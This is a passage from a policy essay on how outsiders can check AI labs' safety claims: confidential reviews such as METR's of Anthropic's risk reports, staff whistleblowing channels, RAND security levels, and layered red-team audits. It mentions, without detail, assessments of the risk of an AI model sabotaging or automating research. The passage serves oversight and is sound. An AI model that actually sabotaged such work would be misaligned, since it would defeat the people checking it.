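The third option is confidential review, in which an independent group sees unpublished evidence and publishes its opinion. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers with access to a lab's secrets can still criticise it in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

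Neither of METR's reviews tested weight security, and a reviewer working from documents may miss a forgotten server. Reviews also don't always happen. Zvi and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

Employees can tell when a published claim is false, and may be the only people who can do so quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy that gives staff more ways to raise possible breaches of its safety policy, including by asking informal questions. At SL4, RAND wants staff who suspect illegitimate access to the weights to know how to report it outside the company as well, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

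A lab could combine these options. An outside team would attack each layer under RAND's conditions and give the full results to the lab and a regulator. The public would get a single page listing the date of the test, the paths it covered, the number of independent layers on each path, and a verdict on every measure.
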